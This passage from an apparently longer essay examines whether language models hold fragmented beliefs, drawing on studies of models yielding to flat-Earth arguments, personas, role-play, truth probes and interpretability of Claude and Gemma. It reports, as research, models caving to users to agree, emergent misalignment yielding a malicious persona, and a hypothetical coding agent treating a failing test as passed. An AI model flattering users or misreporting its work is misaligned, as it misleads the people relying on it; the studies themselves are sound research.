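$$M = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\left|u_k-u_{k-1}\right|$$

where $u_k$ is the probability of the model's original answer after $k$ challenges. The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the differences were small, with medians between about 1 and 3 percentage points per challenge, and in 24 of the 36 combinations the confidence interval included zero.

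More movement also doesn't mean the model was giving in. $M$ is 0.1 whether the probability of its original answer falls from 95% to 85%, then 75%, then 65%, or rises from 65% to 95% in the same steps.

A bigger problem is that most of the statements are unrelated. Learning that Surat is in India shouldn't affect anyone's view of where Palembang is, so a coherent believer should have a stability close to 1 for almost every statement. A score of 0.71 may mean that irrelevant text disturbs the model's beliefs, or only that it disturbs the probe. Dies and colleagues got scores much closer to 1 when they estimated the conditional probabilities in another way, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the absolute scores.

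The measure could still help researchers look for fragments if they recorded which statements make a model drop a belief, as well as how many do. If a model dropped a belief about a drug only when it also saw statements about one group of illnesses, that would suggest its beliefs about those illnesses form a separate body of information. If the statements that had this effect had nothing in common, noise would be a better explanation.

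### A changed belief, a second fragment or mere agreement

One test is to start a new conversation and see whether the original answer comes back. It will, apart from some random variation, because the earlier conversations didn't change the weights. Sokol and colleagues ran five new conversations for each model and claim, and the model began each one by rejecting the false claim, whatever had happened in the others.

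The return of the original answer therefore shows that the weights still carry the information, and that the conversation changed only the model's access to it or its willingness to use it. If a person went back to their old view the next morning, we might doubt that they had ever been persuaded. We don't have the same reason to doubt a model, because even a sincere change of mind ends with the conversation unless the new context includes something from the old one. It is more useful to ask whether the instance changed its belief during the conversation.

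Stuff (2026) describes an experiment in which a passing remark could change a model's answer. The model first made true and false statements about a film or book, then judged in a separate interaction whether each was true. The researchers then mentioned a false statement in passing, for example by saying how much they loved a scene that doesn't exist. Models sometimes accepted statements they had already identified as false. Nobody had argued that the scene existed, so the model probably hadn't been persuaded. Its behavior resembles Norby's example of going along with talk of a man's gold tooth to keep the conversation moving.

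For a model that has started to say that the Earth is flat, three further tests could separate the explanations.

| Test | If the instance changed its belief | If a second fragment took over | If the model merely agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same conversation, have it plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago | It plans for a flat Earth | It plans for a flat Earth | It plans for a round Earth |
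| In a new conversation, recreate the tone and setting without the arguments or the user's opinion | It says the Earth is round | It says the Earth is flat | It says the Earth is round |
| In a new conversation, present the arguments in a document that the user takes no side on | It says the Earth is flat | It says the Earth is round | It says the Earth is round |

The table is based on the assumptions that the arguments changed the belief and that the setting activates the fragment. Real cases could be less clear, and a model playing a character might also plan the flight as if the Earth were flat.

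None of these studies reports running all three tests. Sokol and colleagues came closest to the flight test. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth was flat, it described ships that recede without dipping below the horizon and a Sun that circles overhead like a lamp. These answers had changed along with its answer about the Earth, as they should if it was using a different map. But anyone can work out what a flat Earth would look like without believing in one, and Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have been reasoning from a supposition. They excluded replies that it framed as hypothetical, but they couldn't exclude unannounced pretense. They suggest checking whether the model's internal representation of the claim changes when the model gives in.

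The climate answers that changed after a bare objection seem better explained by a tendency to agree with the user, or by low initial confidence, than by a second fragment. The skeptical arguments that worked on the newer models may have changed the level of certainty required before they asserted anything, which would affect far more than their answers about the Earth's shape. The intimate conversation with DeepSeek Reasoner is a better place to look for a fragment. Researchers could recreate its tone in a new conversation, leave out any mention of the Earth's shape, and ask why ships disappear over the horizon.

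## One divided believer, several believers, or none

If one twin thinks the Earth is round and the other thinks it is flat, neither of them has fragmented beliefs. Fragmentation requires a single believer whose own beliefs are divided. Before we can say that a model has a flat-Earth fragment, we have to decide what holds the beliefs, and there are at least three candidates:

- The weights stay the same in every conversation. If they are the believer, every answer the model gives comes from the same believer.
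- An instance is the weights together with one context. If instances are the believers, two people who ask the same question in separate conversations are talking to two believers.
- A persona, such as the default assistant, can appear in many conversations, and one conversation can contain several personas.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that we shouldn't expect a model as a whole to have beliefs when it is trained on text by people who disagree, and that only the authors it models in a particular context have them. To illustrate, Andreas imagines an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe every statement on one list, B-type authors believe every statement on another, and O-type authors believe everything on both, including any contradictions. Each article has a single author, who writes only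 what they believe, and nothing in the article identifies the author's type.

Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long, and trained a small language model on them. Of the articles the model then wrote, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an O-type author. Its articles could contradict one another, but most contained statements from only one list.

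To do this, the model has to work out from the text so far who is probably writing. Suppose the two lists are equally long and don't overlap, so that an O-type author picks from the A list half of the time. If the first $k$ statements all come from the A list, the probability that the author is A-type is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{3}}{\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^k} = \frac{1}{1+2^{-k}}$$

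The probability that an author is A-type is 67% after one statement from the A-type list and 97% after five. Andreas found that a probe could identify the type of author from the model's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. If each statement is one token, that is close to the best possible accuracy, because one O-type author in 16 will have picked all five statements from the same list by chance. When Andreas started the model with the average activations from A-type articles, it wrote like an A-type author 89% of the time.

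The experiment is very simple. Real authors write for a purpose and don't list facts at random. Andreas also points out that real models don't infer their authors as cleanly as the toy model does. GPT-3 once wrote about someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then added that she always made it for them when they were a child. The toy model also had no post-training, which teaches a model to write mostly as one author, the assistant.

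We also can't determine from the encyclopedia how many believers there are. Suppose we replaced the A-type and B-type authors with authors whose beliefs are fragmented, each of whom uses only the A list for half of their articles and only the B list for the rest. The text would have the same statistics, and a model trained on it would learn the same thing. So two people could agree about everything the model will write while one says it contains several believers and the other says it is one divided believer. They would need some other reason to prefer one description.

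Adding up opinions can also produce contradictions, even without separate believers or fragments. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* suggests this happens in pretraining. Here is an invented example with three authors, each of whom is consistent.

| | The shrub is an azalea | All azaleas are poisonous | The shrub is poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Yes | Yes | Yes |
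| Second author | Yes | No | No |
| Third author | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that adopted the most common answer to each question would contradict itself, even though none of its sources did. In DebateLab@KIT's experiments, models became much more consistent after training on text they had written about their opinions and what followed from them. Training can evidently make the answers from one set of weights more consistent, whether we attribute those answers to one believer, several, or none.

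### Conversations and characters

The philosopher David Chalmers avoids the question of whether language models have real beliefs by speaking of quasi-beliefs. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behavior as that of something with the belief. According to the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (Simons Foundation), we are talking to quasi-agents tied to the thread of a conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds these concepts useful but thinks Chalmers focuses too much on the mechanics of the conversation.

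Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarize Chalmers's argument for this view. The model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across contexts to have one coherent character. Hardware is no better, because a data center in New York may process one message and a data center in Texas the next, and each machine handles many conversations at once. An instance avoids these problems. But a service may switch models mid-conversation, so Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the last.

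On Chalmers's view, then, conflicting answers in two conversations come from two quasi-agents that disagree. If the answers conflict within one conversation, a single quasi-agent has changed its quasi-belief or is inconsistent.

Chalmers requires, among other things, that a quasi-agent's apparent beliefs and desires be coherent. This requirement is reasonable, but relying on it alone is risky. If we draw the boundaries of each believer so that its beliefs are always coherent, no evidence could show that a believer is divided.

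Beckmann and Butlin offer a reason, independent of coherence, to favor the instance. As a network processes each token, it stores activations that it can use when processing later tokens. These activations link the steps of one conversation, but they don't link separate conversations. In one example, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active at the line break, before Claude began the new line, and it guided the words leading up to the rhyme. If another model took over after the first two words, it would receive those words but not the plan to use "rabbit", and might end the line with "habit" instead. So Beckmann and Butlin, unlike Chalmers, think a conversation with two models contains two minds.

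Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the believers are personas. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers traced this to persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice. Pushing the activations along one of these directions changes the model's behavior on almost every subject. Beckmann and Butlin argue that training on code can't have taught the model malicious opinions about medicine and politics. They think the weights must already have contained ways of reaching such opinions, which the training made accessible.

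They describe a model as having a large repertoire of inferences, some of which may contradict others, and the persona as determining which are active. Lewis described his own beliefs similarly, as appearing sometimes as one consistent body and sometimes as another. The model could be one divided believer, but Beckmann and Butlin suggest that each persona might be a mind of its own. On their instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. On their model-persona view, a mind is the machinery in the model that produces a persona, so the same mind can take part in many conversations at once.

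The table shows what each view implies about two conflicting answers from the same model.

| What holds the beliefs | Separate conversations, same persona | One conversation, before and after a change of persona | One conversation, same persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | One believer | One believer | One believer |
| The instance or the thread | Two believers | One believer | One believer |
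| The persona within one conversation | Two believers | Two believers | One believer |
| The persona across conversations | One believer | Two believers | One believer |

Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between the instance view and the two persona views. In one of their experiments, a long conversation had led the model Qwen 3 32B to act as a conscious being. They altered the activations stored from its earlier replies but left the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times with the original activations and a language model all ten times with the altered ones. So the persona depended partly on the stored activations, not just on the text.

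Counting minds by persona across conversations works only if personas have clear boundaries, and there is little evidence that they do. In a study of 275 characters, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation in the activations of one model, Gemma 2 27B. But things that vary along only a few dimensions can still shade into one another, as colors do along three. Beckmann and Butlin point to better evidence that the assistant and the malicious persona are distinct, since models tend to settle into each and are hard to move out of it. Even if personas are distinct, they might be more like personalities than minds. Phineas Gage, a railroad worker, is usually thought to have remained the same person even though his character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain.

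A model that can name Brad Pitt's German voice actor in German but not in Japanese is presumably the same assistant in both languages. On the model-persona view, it is one believer with uneven access to what it knows. If it gave a different name in Japanese and stuck to it, that one believer would have conflicting beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin consider a similar case in which two users tell the same persona contradictory things about a recent event and it believes each of them. They reply that the two branches of its mind have had different experiences, much as a person believes different things at different times. This reply doesn't explain a conflict in which only the language of the question differs, so such a conflict would be a good candidate for fragmentation.

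### How much do instances share?

When Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case, instances that shared a line of reasoning agreed more closely than instances that didn't. But answers given after one line were usually somewhat useful for predicting answers given after another, so the instances had something in common. Smolin and Wilder conclude that instances with the same weights tend to have similar beliefs, but that it is sometimes still useful to distinguish them.

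This shows that "what does the model believe about this case?" can have a much vaguer answer than "what does this instance believe now?" But it doesn't show that each instance is a separate believer. A doctor who thought about the same patient on five different mornings might also reach five somewhat different conclusions, and be more consistent on any one morning than from one to the next.

### Does a character have beliefs?

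*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) gives the example of Roberta, who plays the Ruthless Queen in *Dungeons and Dragons*. The Queen thinks life was better before bards came to court. Roberta doesn't have to agree. She has beliefs about how the Queen thinks, and she wants to keep the game going. If a model plays characters in the same way, what a character says doesn't show that the model has a second set of beliefs about the world.

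Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer depended on the role it was given. When told to be a preschool student, the model said it didn't know the square root of 27 and suggested playing with blocks. When told to be a graduate student, or given no role, it correctly answered $3\sqrt{3}$.

Anthropic traced part of the process inside the model. The word "preschool" activated representations of young children and of role-playing as a child, which strengthened the response "I don't know". A representation of the problem's difficulty also contributed. While playing the preschooler, the model readily answered a question about the square root of 25, but artificially strengthening the difficulty representation made it more likely to refuse that question too.

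If the child the model is playing is a believer, it really doesn't know the root of 27. If the instance is the believer, it either knows the answer and is pretending not to, or has temporarily lost access to it. The traced process favors pretending, because the model seems to work out what a child would find hard. But the analysis covers only one prompt, Anthropic presents it as preliminary, and it doesn't show whether the model represented the root anywhere while playing the child.

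Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested the question on a larger scale. They had models play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. Among statements that are false today, they compared those the character would have accepted, such as that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves, with those the character would have rejected.

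They used a probe to test whether the character's false beliefs looked more like truths in the model's activations when the model played the character. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. They also had the model assert a claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training.

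| Training | Rise in the probe's score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A longer program meant to instill the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 answers identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but it usually abandoned the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. It stood by 65% of the true claims that the character would have accepted, so it wasn't just giving in to every challenge. Simply telling the model whom to play changed its activations very little. A model playing Darwin therefore doesn't seem to have a Victorian fragment that takes over from its modern beliefs.

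The longer program had more effect, and the resulting models also denied modern truths more often than the original model did. The figures for emergent misalignment aren't directly comparable with the others because they come from different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities. Training changed the weights in both cases, and a model that believes something new after training is no more divided than a person who has changed their mind. To look for a fragment, researchers could bring out the malicious persona through conversation instead of training, then run the same tests.

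The probe has limits too. It may respond to how plausible a statement sounds. After the training on 300 answers, it gave the characters' false beliefs an average score of 0.43, close to the middle of the scale. Sturgeon and colleagues read the activations while the statement was in the user's part of the conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin found signs that the model's persona isn't active while it processes the user's words. This could be a serious problem, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statement in the model's own part.

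The default assistant may also be partly a character. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training Qwen3 on documents that said Qwen3 held a particular belief and that the belief was false. The model then acted on the belief when its instructions identified it as Qwen3, but not otherwise. This looks like a fragment that the name activates, but because the documents said the belief was false, the model may only have learned to play the part.

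### When to use the word "belief"

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan recommends caution in using the word "belief" at all. Shanahan is asking when the word is appropriate, not claiming that language models can't have beliefs. Shanahan thinks its original use is to describe the activity of people and animals that find things out by interacting with the world. If you ask someone whether a pot is full of water, they can go and look, and then change what they say and do, but a simple chatbot can't.

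Shanahan therefore ranks systems by how well the word "belief" applies to them. A network that only computes probabilities for the next token doesn't behave in any way, so it is misleading to speak of its beliefs. We can speak loosely of a chatbot's beliefs, as when we say that ChatGPT thinks a colleague wrote a certain paper. The word applies better to systems that can also see images, search the web or run programs, and best to those that control a robot or a body in a simulated world.

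On this approach, when a simple chatbot gives conflicting answers to two prompts, we can describe the answers without saying that anyone believes two things. *Divided belief* would be a more natural description of a coding agent that sees a test fail and plans a repair in one file while treating the test as passed in another. *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, which Shanahan co-wrote, suggests another option: we can use ordinary psychological words for the character a model plays without ascribing human traits to the model.

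Shanahan's caution is useful, but it doesn't settle how many believers there are once a system is sophisticated enough to be called a believer. An agent that can run programs and search the web may still do so in thousands of separate conversations.

### When a contradiction is a fault

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask in *Are Language Models Rational?* whether language models ought to be coherent at all. They compare a person, who is irrational if they hold contradictory beliefs, with a toaster, to which standards of rationality don't apply.

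Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model that has only been through pretraining generally has no beliefs, and that norms of coherence don't apply to it. They start from the idea that beliefs are supposed to be true. Imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant is fine even if you aren't one, but believing it would be a mistake. During pretraining, a model's internal states are supposed to help it predict text, and text by people who disagree with each other is incoherent. So such a model may be predicting text well when it contradicts itself.

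Post-training can change this by rewarding truthful answers. The model's internal states then acquire a further purpose, to be true, and can count as beliefs. The model ought to avoid believing contradictory statements, since they can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is weaker if the people who rate the answers reward those that match what they already believe.

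They extend the argument to degrees of belief. Suppose a believer gives a probability of 0.6 to a drug being safe and also 0.6 to its being unsafe. We can score each probability by its squared distance from the truth, where 1 is true and 0 is false. If the drug is safe, the total penalty is

$$(1-0.6)^2+(0-0.6)^2 = 0.52$$

The penalty is the same if the drug is unsafe. A believer who gave 0.5 to each would have a penalty of 0.50 either way, so the incoherent believer does worse than necessary whether or not the drug is safe.

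Now suppose one instance gives a probability of 0.6 to the drug being safe and 0.4 to its being unsafe, while another instance gives the reverse. Each is coherent, and neither could be sure of improving its score by changing its probabilities. Taking 0.6 from each produces the incoherent pair, but if instances are the believers, none of them holds both numbers. The contradiction is a failure of rationality only if a single believer, such as the weights or a persona that spans both conversations, holds both.

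Even then, it may be hard to tell why a model contradicts itself. Hofweber and colleagues point out that models learn both to reproduce incoherent text and to tell the truth, so a model that contradicts itself may be failing to tell the truth because it has learned to reproduce the incoherence. They suggest training models on text whose degree of incoherence is known, so that researchers can tell how much of a model's inconsistency comes from the text.

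The number of believers makes little difference to a patient who has asked both instances about the drug. If the patient gets two unhedged answers, one that the drug is safe and one that it isn't, at least one of them is wrong.

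## What the model's internal activations show

A model can give two conflicting answers because it draws on different information for each, or because it turns the same information into an answer in two different ways. Researchers can try to tell which is happening by tracing and altering the activations that lead to each answer.

Claude seems to hold fragmented beliefs. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Anthropic found that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and a separate, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Anthropic researcher Josh Batson compared the model to a book that calls pizza the best food on page 5 and pasta the best food on page 17. He said, "What does the book really think? And you're like: 'It's a book!'" The published evidence supports a narrower claim than this.

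### Checking that bananas are yellow

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model checked the color using attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Concordance heads linked the color to the banana when the two matched, and discordance heads linked them when the question said "red" instead. The researchers had expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

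To test this account, the researchers weakened a representation of yellow and strengthened one of red in the input to these heads, without changing the question. The model's answer switched from yes to no. Altering a single head's output could also reverse an answer, though a larger change was needed to turn a no into a yes. They suggest that the model may accept a statement only if it passes several checks, but reject it after one clear mismatch.

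The same heads helped the model check that 18 + 5 = 23. It apparently detected that the numbers fitted a sequence that goes up in fives, again without seeming to calculate the sum first. This suggests how a model could produce 15 when asked for 7 + 8 and then fail to confirm that answer, as ChatGPT once did.

However, Kamath and colleagues traced only the check, not how Claude comes up with "yellow" when someone asks what color bananas are, so their experiment can't show that the two processes are unconnected. The check depends on a learned match between bananas and yellow, and Claude may use the same match to name the color. Kamath and colleagues also call their conclusion about the heads preliminary.

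Even two separate processes wouldn't have to involve two beliefs. As they point out, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without doing the multiplication, because the answer is far too large, and we wouldn't say that this person has a second belief about arithmetic.

The comparison to a book therefore claims much more than this experiment shows. The text on page 5 of a book has no effect on the text on page 17. But all of Claude's answers about bananas come from one network, and a single representation of bananas could take part in many of its calculations, though we don't yet know how often that happens.

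### Marks on correct answers

When Claude answered yes about the banana, the concordance heads led to what Kamath and colleagues call "correct answer" features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers have matched with a concept. If a model marked everything it treated as correct with the same feature, that feature would be a natural candidate for a belief.

"Correct answer" features also appeared when Claude had to choose whether World War II ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. They were active on 1945, and attention heads at the end of the prompt used them to find the right option and copy its letter. Suppressing the features on 1945 and adding them to another year shifted the model's answer. The researchers couldn't trace in any detail how the model computes these features.

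*"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that models don't answer multiple choice questions mainly by marking the correct option as they read it. A language model processes text from left to right, and later tokens can't change the activations of earlier ones. If the options come before the question, the model can't identify the correct one while reading them. Yet some Llama 3 models do well in both orders. In the three combinations of model and question type that the post examined, accuracy was at least 90% in both orders, and nearly the same attention heads contributed most to the answer in each.

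This is a good objection to treating the features as a complete explanation, but the experiment on Claude still shows that they affect the answer when the question comes first. The post covers only Llama 3 and includes the caveat that a list of heads gives an incomplete picture, since the same heads could use a mark when there is one and other information when there isn't. Even so, if the mark exists only in some formats, its absence in the others doesn't show that the model has no view.

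### Training a truth probe

Researchers can also look for a mark of truth without tracing any particular answer, by training a probe. They start with many statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly." They feed each statement to the model and record the activations at its last token, at one layer of the network, as a list of numbers $h$. They then choose a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the formula

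$$\Pr(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

matches the labels as well as possible. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further a statement's activations lie along it, the more confidently the probe calls the statement true. Finally, the researchers test the probe on statements they left out of the training.

A high score shows that something in the activations goes along with truth in that set of statements. It may not be truth itself. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the true statements in such sets also tend to be ones that most Westerners believe or that anyone can easily verify online. They propose four criteria for deciding whether an internal representation is like a belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

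- **Accuracy:** What the probe reads as true should mostly be true, at least on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** The readings should fit together. If "Paris is in France" reads as true, "Paris is not in France" should read as false, and a rewording that keeps the meaning shouldn't change the reading.
- **Uniformity:** The same way of reading the activations should work for cities, numbers, people and other subjects.
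- **Use:** The model should rely on the representation when it decides what to write. Suppose it advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood, its advice should get worse.

The uniformity criterion assumes that a model represents its beliefs in a unified way. Herrmann and Levinstein say the criterion makes sense if we are looking for a "single, unified belief-representation", but they allow that a model might track the truth piecemeal. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. They want uniformity largely for practical reasons, because a probe that works on every subject could tell us what a model believes about questions we can't answer ourselves.

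A model with fragmented beliefs might therefore fail the uniformity test without lacking beliefs. But uniformity is about how a model encodes truth, while fragmentation is about which information guides the model and when. A model could encode truth differently for cities and for plants and never contradict itself. It could also encode truth the same way everywhere and still treat a claim as true in one context and false in another.

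### When probes stop working

Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier retested a set of probes originally trained on statements without negations. On common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance, when the researchers added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France." This happened even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. A probe could fail this way if it responds to how well "Paris" and "France" go together, regardless of the rest of the sentence. That would be a fault in the probe and wouldn't show that the model has separate beliefs for positive and negative statements.

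Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the truth direction can differ even between closely related groups of statements, such as positive and negated statements about cities. One explanation they proposed was that models encode truth separately for each type of statement. Herrmann and Levinstein regard the finding as weak evidence against uniformity, since better methods might find a common pattern. For instance, probes work better at later layers when sentences are more complex, so a method that accounted for this might work for both simple and complex sentences.

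A probe can also fail when the context changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied mainly Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions and gave the model each question with both possible answers. They used the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to train a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, training it on 90% of the general questions and keeping the rest for testing. Then they placed a conversation before the questions.

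In the first conversation, the user said it was opposite day, and the model gave a couple of deliberately wrong answers. The probe's readings reversed, so that wrong answers looked true. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was about to give, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to recognize true answers whether or not the model was giving them.

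They summarized the new probe's readings with a margin. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the right and wrong answers, then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \left[\phi(q,a^+) - \phi(q,a^-)\right]$$

If the right answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong one scores −3, that question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3 instead. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe gives the wrong answers higher truth scores than the right ones.

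The researchers used two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model discusses the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of each conversation. The model's accuracy on the same questions followed a similar pattern.

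| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | Not tested | 0% |

For the consciousness questions, the researchers counted the model as correct when it denied having experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra questions don't have this problem.

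Replaying a script that Gemma hadn't produced had much the same effect on its activations as a live conversation. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma and small in the 4-billion-weight version.

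Gemma's readings changed on one topic and stayed the same on others, and returning to a role brought the earlier readings back. This resembles Lewis's two maps of Princeton, which disagreed on some points and agreed on others. But the readings would follow the same pattern if the probe measured which answer suits the current role, and Lampinen and colleagues prefer that interpretation to a change in what the model believes. Including opposite day in the training ruled out one simple confusion between truth and expected behavior, but there could be others.

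Another limitation is that the researchers read the activations after the answer was already in the context, so these readings can't show what caused the answer. In separate tests, they altered activations before the answer and found that the same change could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that telling a model which historical figure to play barely changed their probe's readings. This result and the weak effect of stories suggest that a model's activations change more when the context makes it appear to have already played a role than when the context only describes the role. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different probes and questions.

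### One judgment and several answer formats

Other experiments have found internal mechanisms that different tasks share. Companies often use language models to grade text, and the grade can depend on the answer format they ask for. Gemma 3 12B read two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake and rated their similarity at 3 out of 5. When asked the same question in yes-or-no form, it answered that they weren't similar.

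In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such conflicts in five models. They compared pairs of prompts that deserved different ratings and estimated which network connections accounted for the difference. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections to their original state recovered nearly all of the effect on the rating.

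They then traced the connections for a classification version of each task, such as one with yes-or-no answers. They use "latent evaluator" for the parts that both versions used and "task formatters" for the parts specific to one version. When Gemma 3 12B judged whether sentences were grammatical, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analyzed served both formats, 9 served only ratings and 5 served only classification.

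To test whether the shared part carries the judgment, the researchers recorded its activations while a model gave a top rating, then inserted them while the model answered a prompt that would normally get a "No". If the two formats share a judgment, the answer should change to "Yes". In Qwen2.5 7B, it did in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks and in 66% on the fifth. This is strong evidence that this model uses the same judgment in both formats.

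The results for the other four models were much weaker. Across all five models, the transfer changed fewer than 10% of answers in 11 of the 24 combinations with results. Feldhus and colleagues mostly attribute the failures to the formatters not responding to the transferred judgment. They support this with tests in which pushing the activations along a single direction changed the answer even where transferring the whole pattern didn't. But they concede that in the failed cases, the evaluator's pattern might depend on the format. This test alone can't refute their theory if successful transfers are treated as evidence of a shared judgment and failed ones only as evidence of a problem with the formatters.

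Where the theory holds, a single belief could produce both answers about the boy. A middling internal score could produce a 3 on the rating scale and still fall below the cut-off for a yes. Smolin and Wilder explained their weaker models' decisions in much the same way.

### Information that many tasks can read

A common judgment could still be specific to grading. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) looks for representations that serve many kinds of task. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which the brain has many specialized processes, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. The paper tests whether language models have something that works similarly, but takes no position on whether they have experiences.

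For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers estimated how a small change in the activations would affect the chance of the model producing that word, either next or later in the text. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts to find a direction in the activations for that word. A direction can be active without the model saying the word. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" became active, though neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

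The test of flexible generalization is whether one representation can serve several questions. The researchers gave the model prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and made the same swap in each, replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China". The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. If the model used a separate representation of the country for each question, we wouldn't expect the same swap to work for all three.

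The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each category and 12 swaps per question. The new answer became the model's top choice in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 trials, or 53%. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original word's direction was only weakly active, so the model may have represented those concepts in a form that the method misses. For example, the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence of a separate store.

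A successful swap shows only that several processes can read which country is under discussion. The facts they then look up, such as the names of capitals and languages, could still be stored in one place or in many.

In another example, the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" became active along with the Chinese answer. When they swapped these for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". The model evidently uses at least some of the same representations in both languages. This fits Goldman and colleagues' finding that many facts carry over between languages, but an antonym is much more common in Chinese text than the name of Brad Pitt's German voice actor, so the result may not extend to such rare facts.

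### Saying one thing while doing another

The workspace isn't involved in everything the model does. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

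The researchers found the same split with line length. Claude can continue a text whose lines all break at about the same width, so it must keep track of how long they are. While it was only continuing the text, no directions for numbers were active. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, these directions became active and Claude answered 46. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where Claude broke its lines.

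The split resembles that of Elga and Rayo's patient, who could put a card through a slot but couldn't report the slot's angle. Claude also seems to have information that guides an action by one route and a report by another. But the researchers created this conflict with the swap. Without it, Claude correctly reported that the passage was in Spanish and continued it in Spanish. The experiments show that what this model says can conflict with what it does, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

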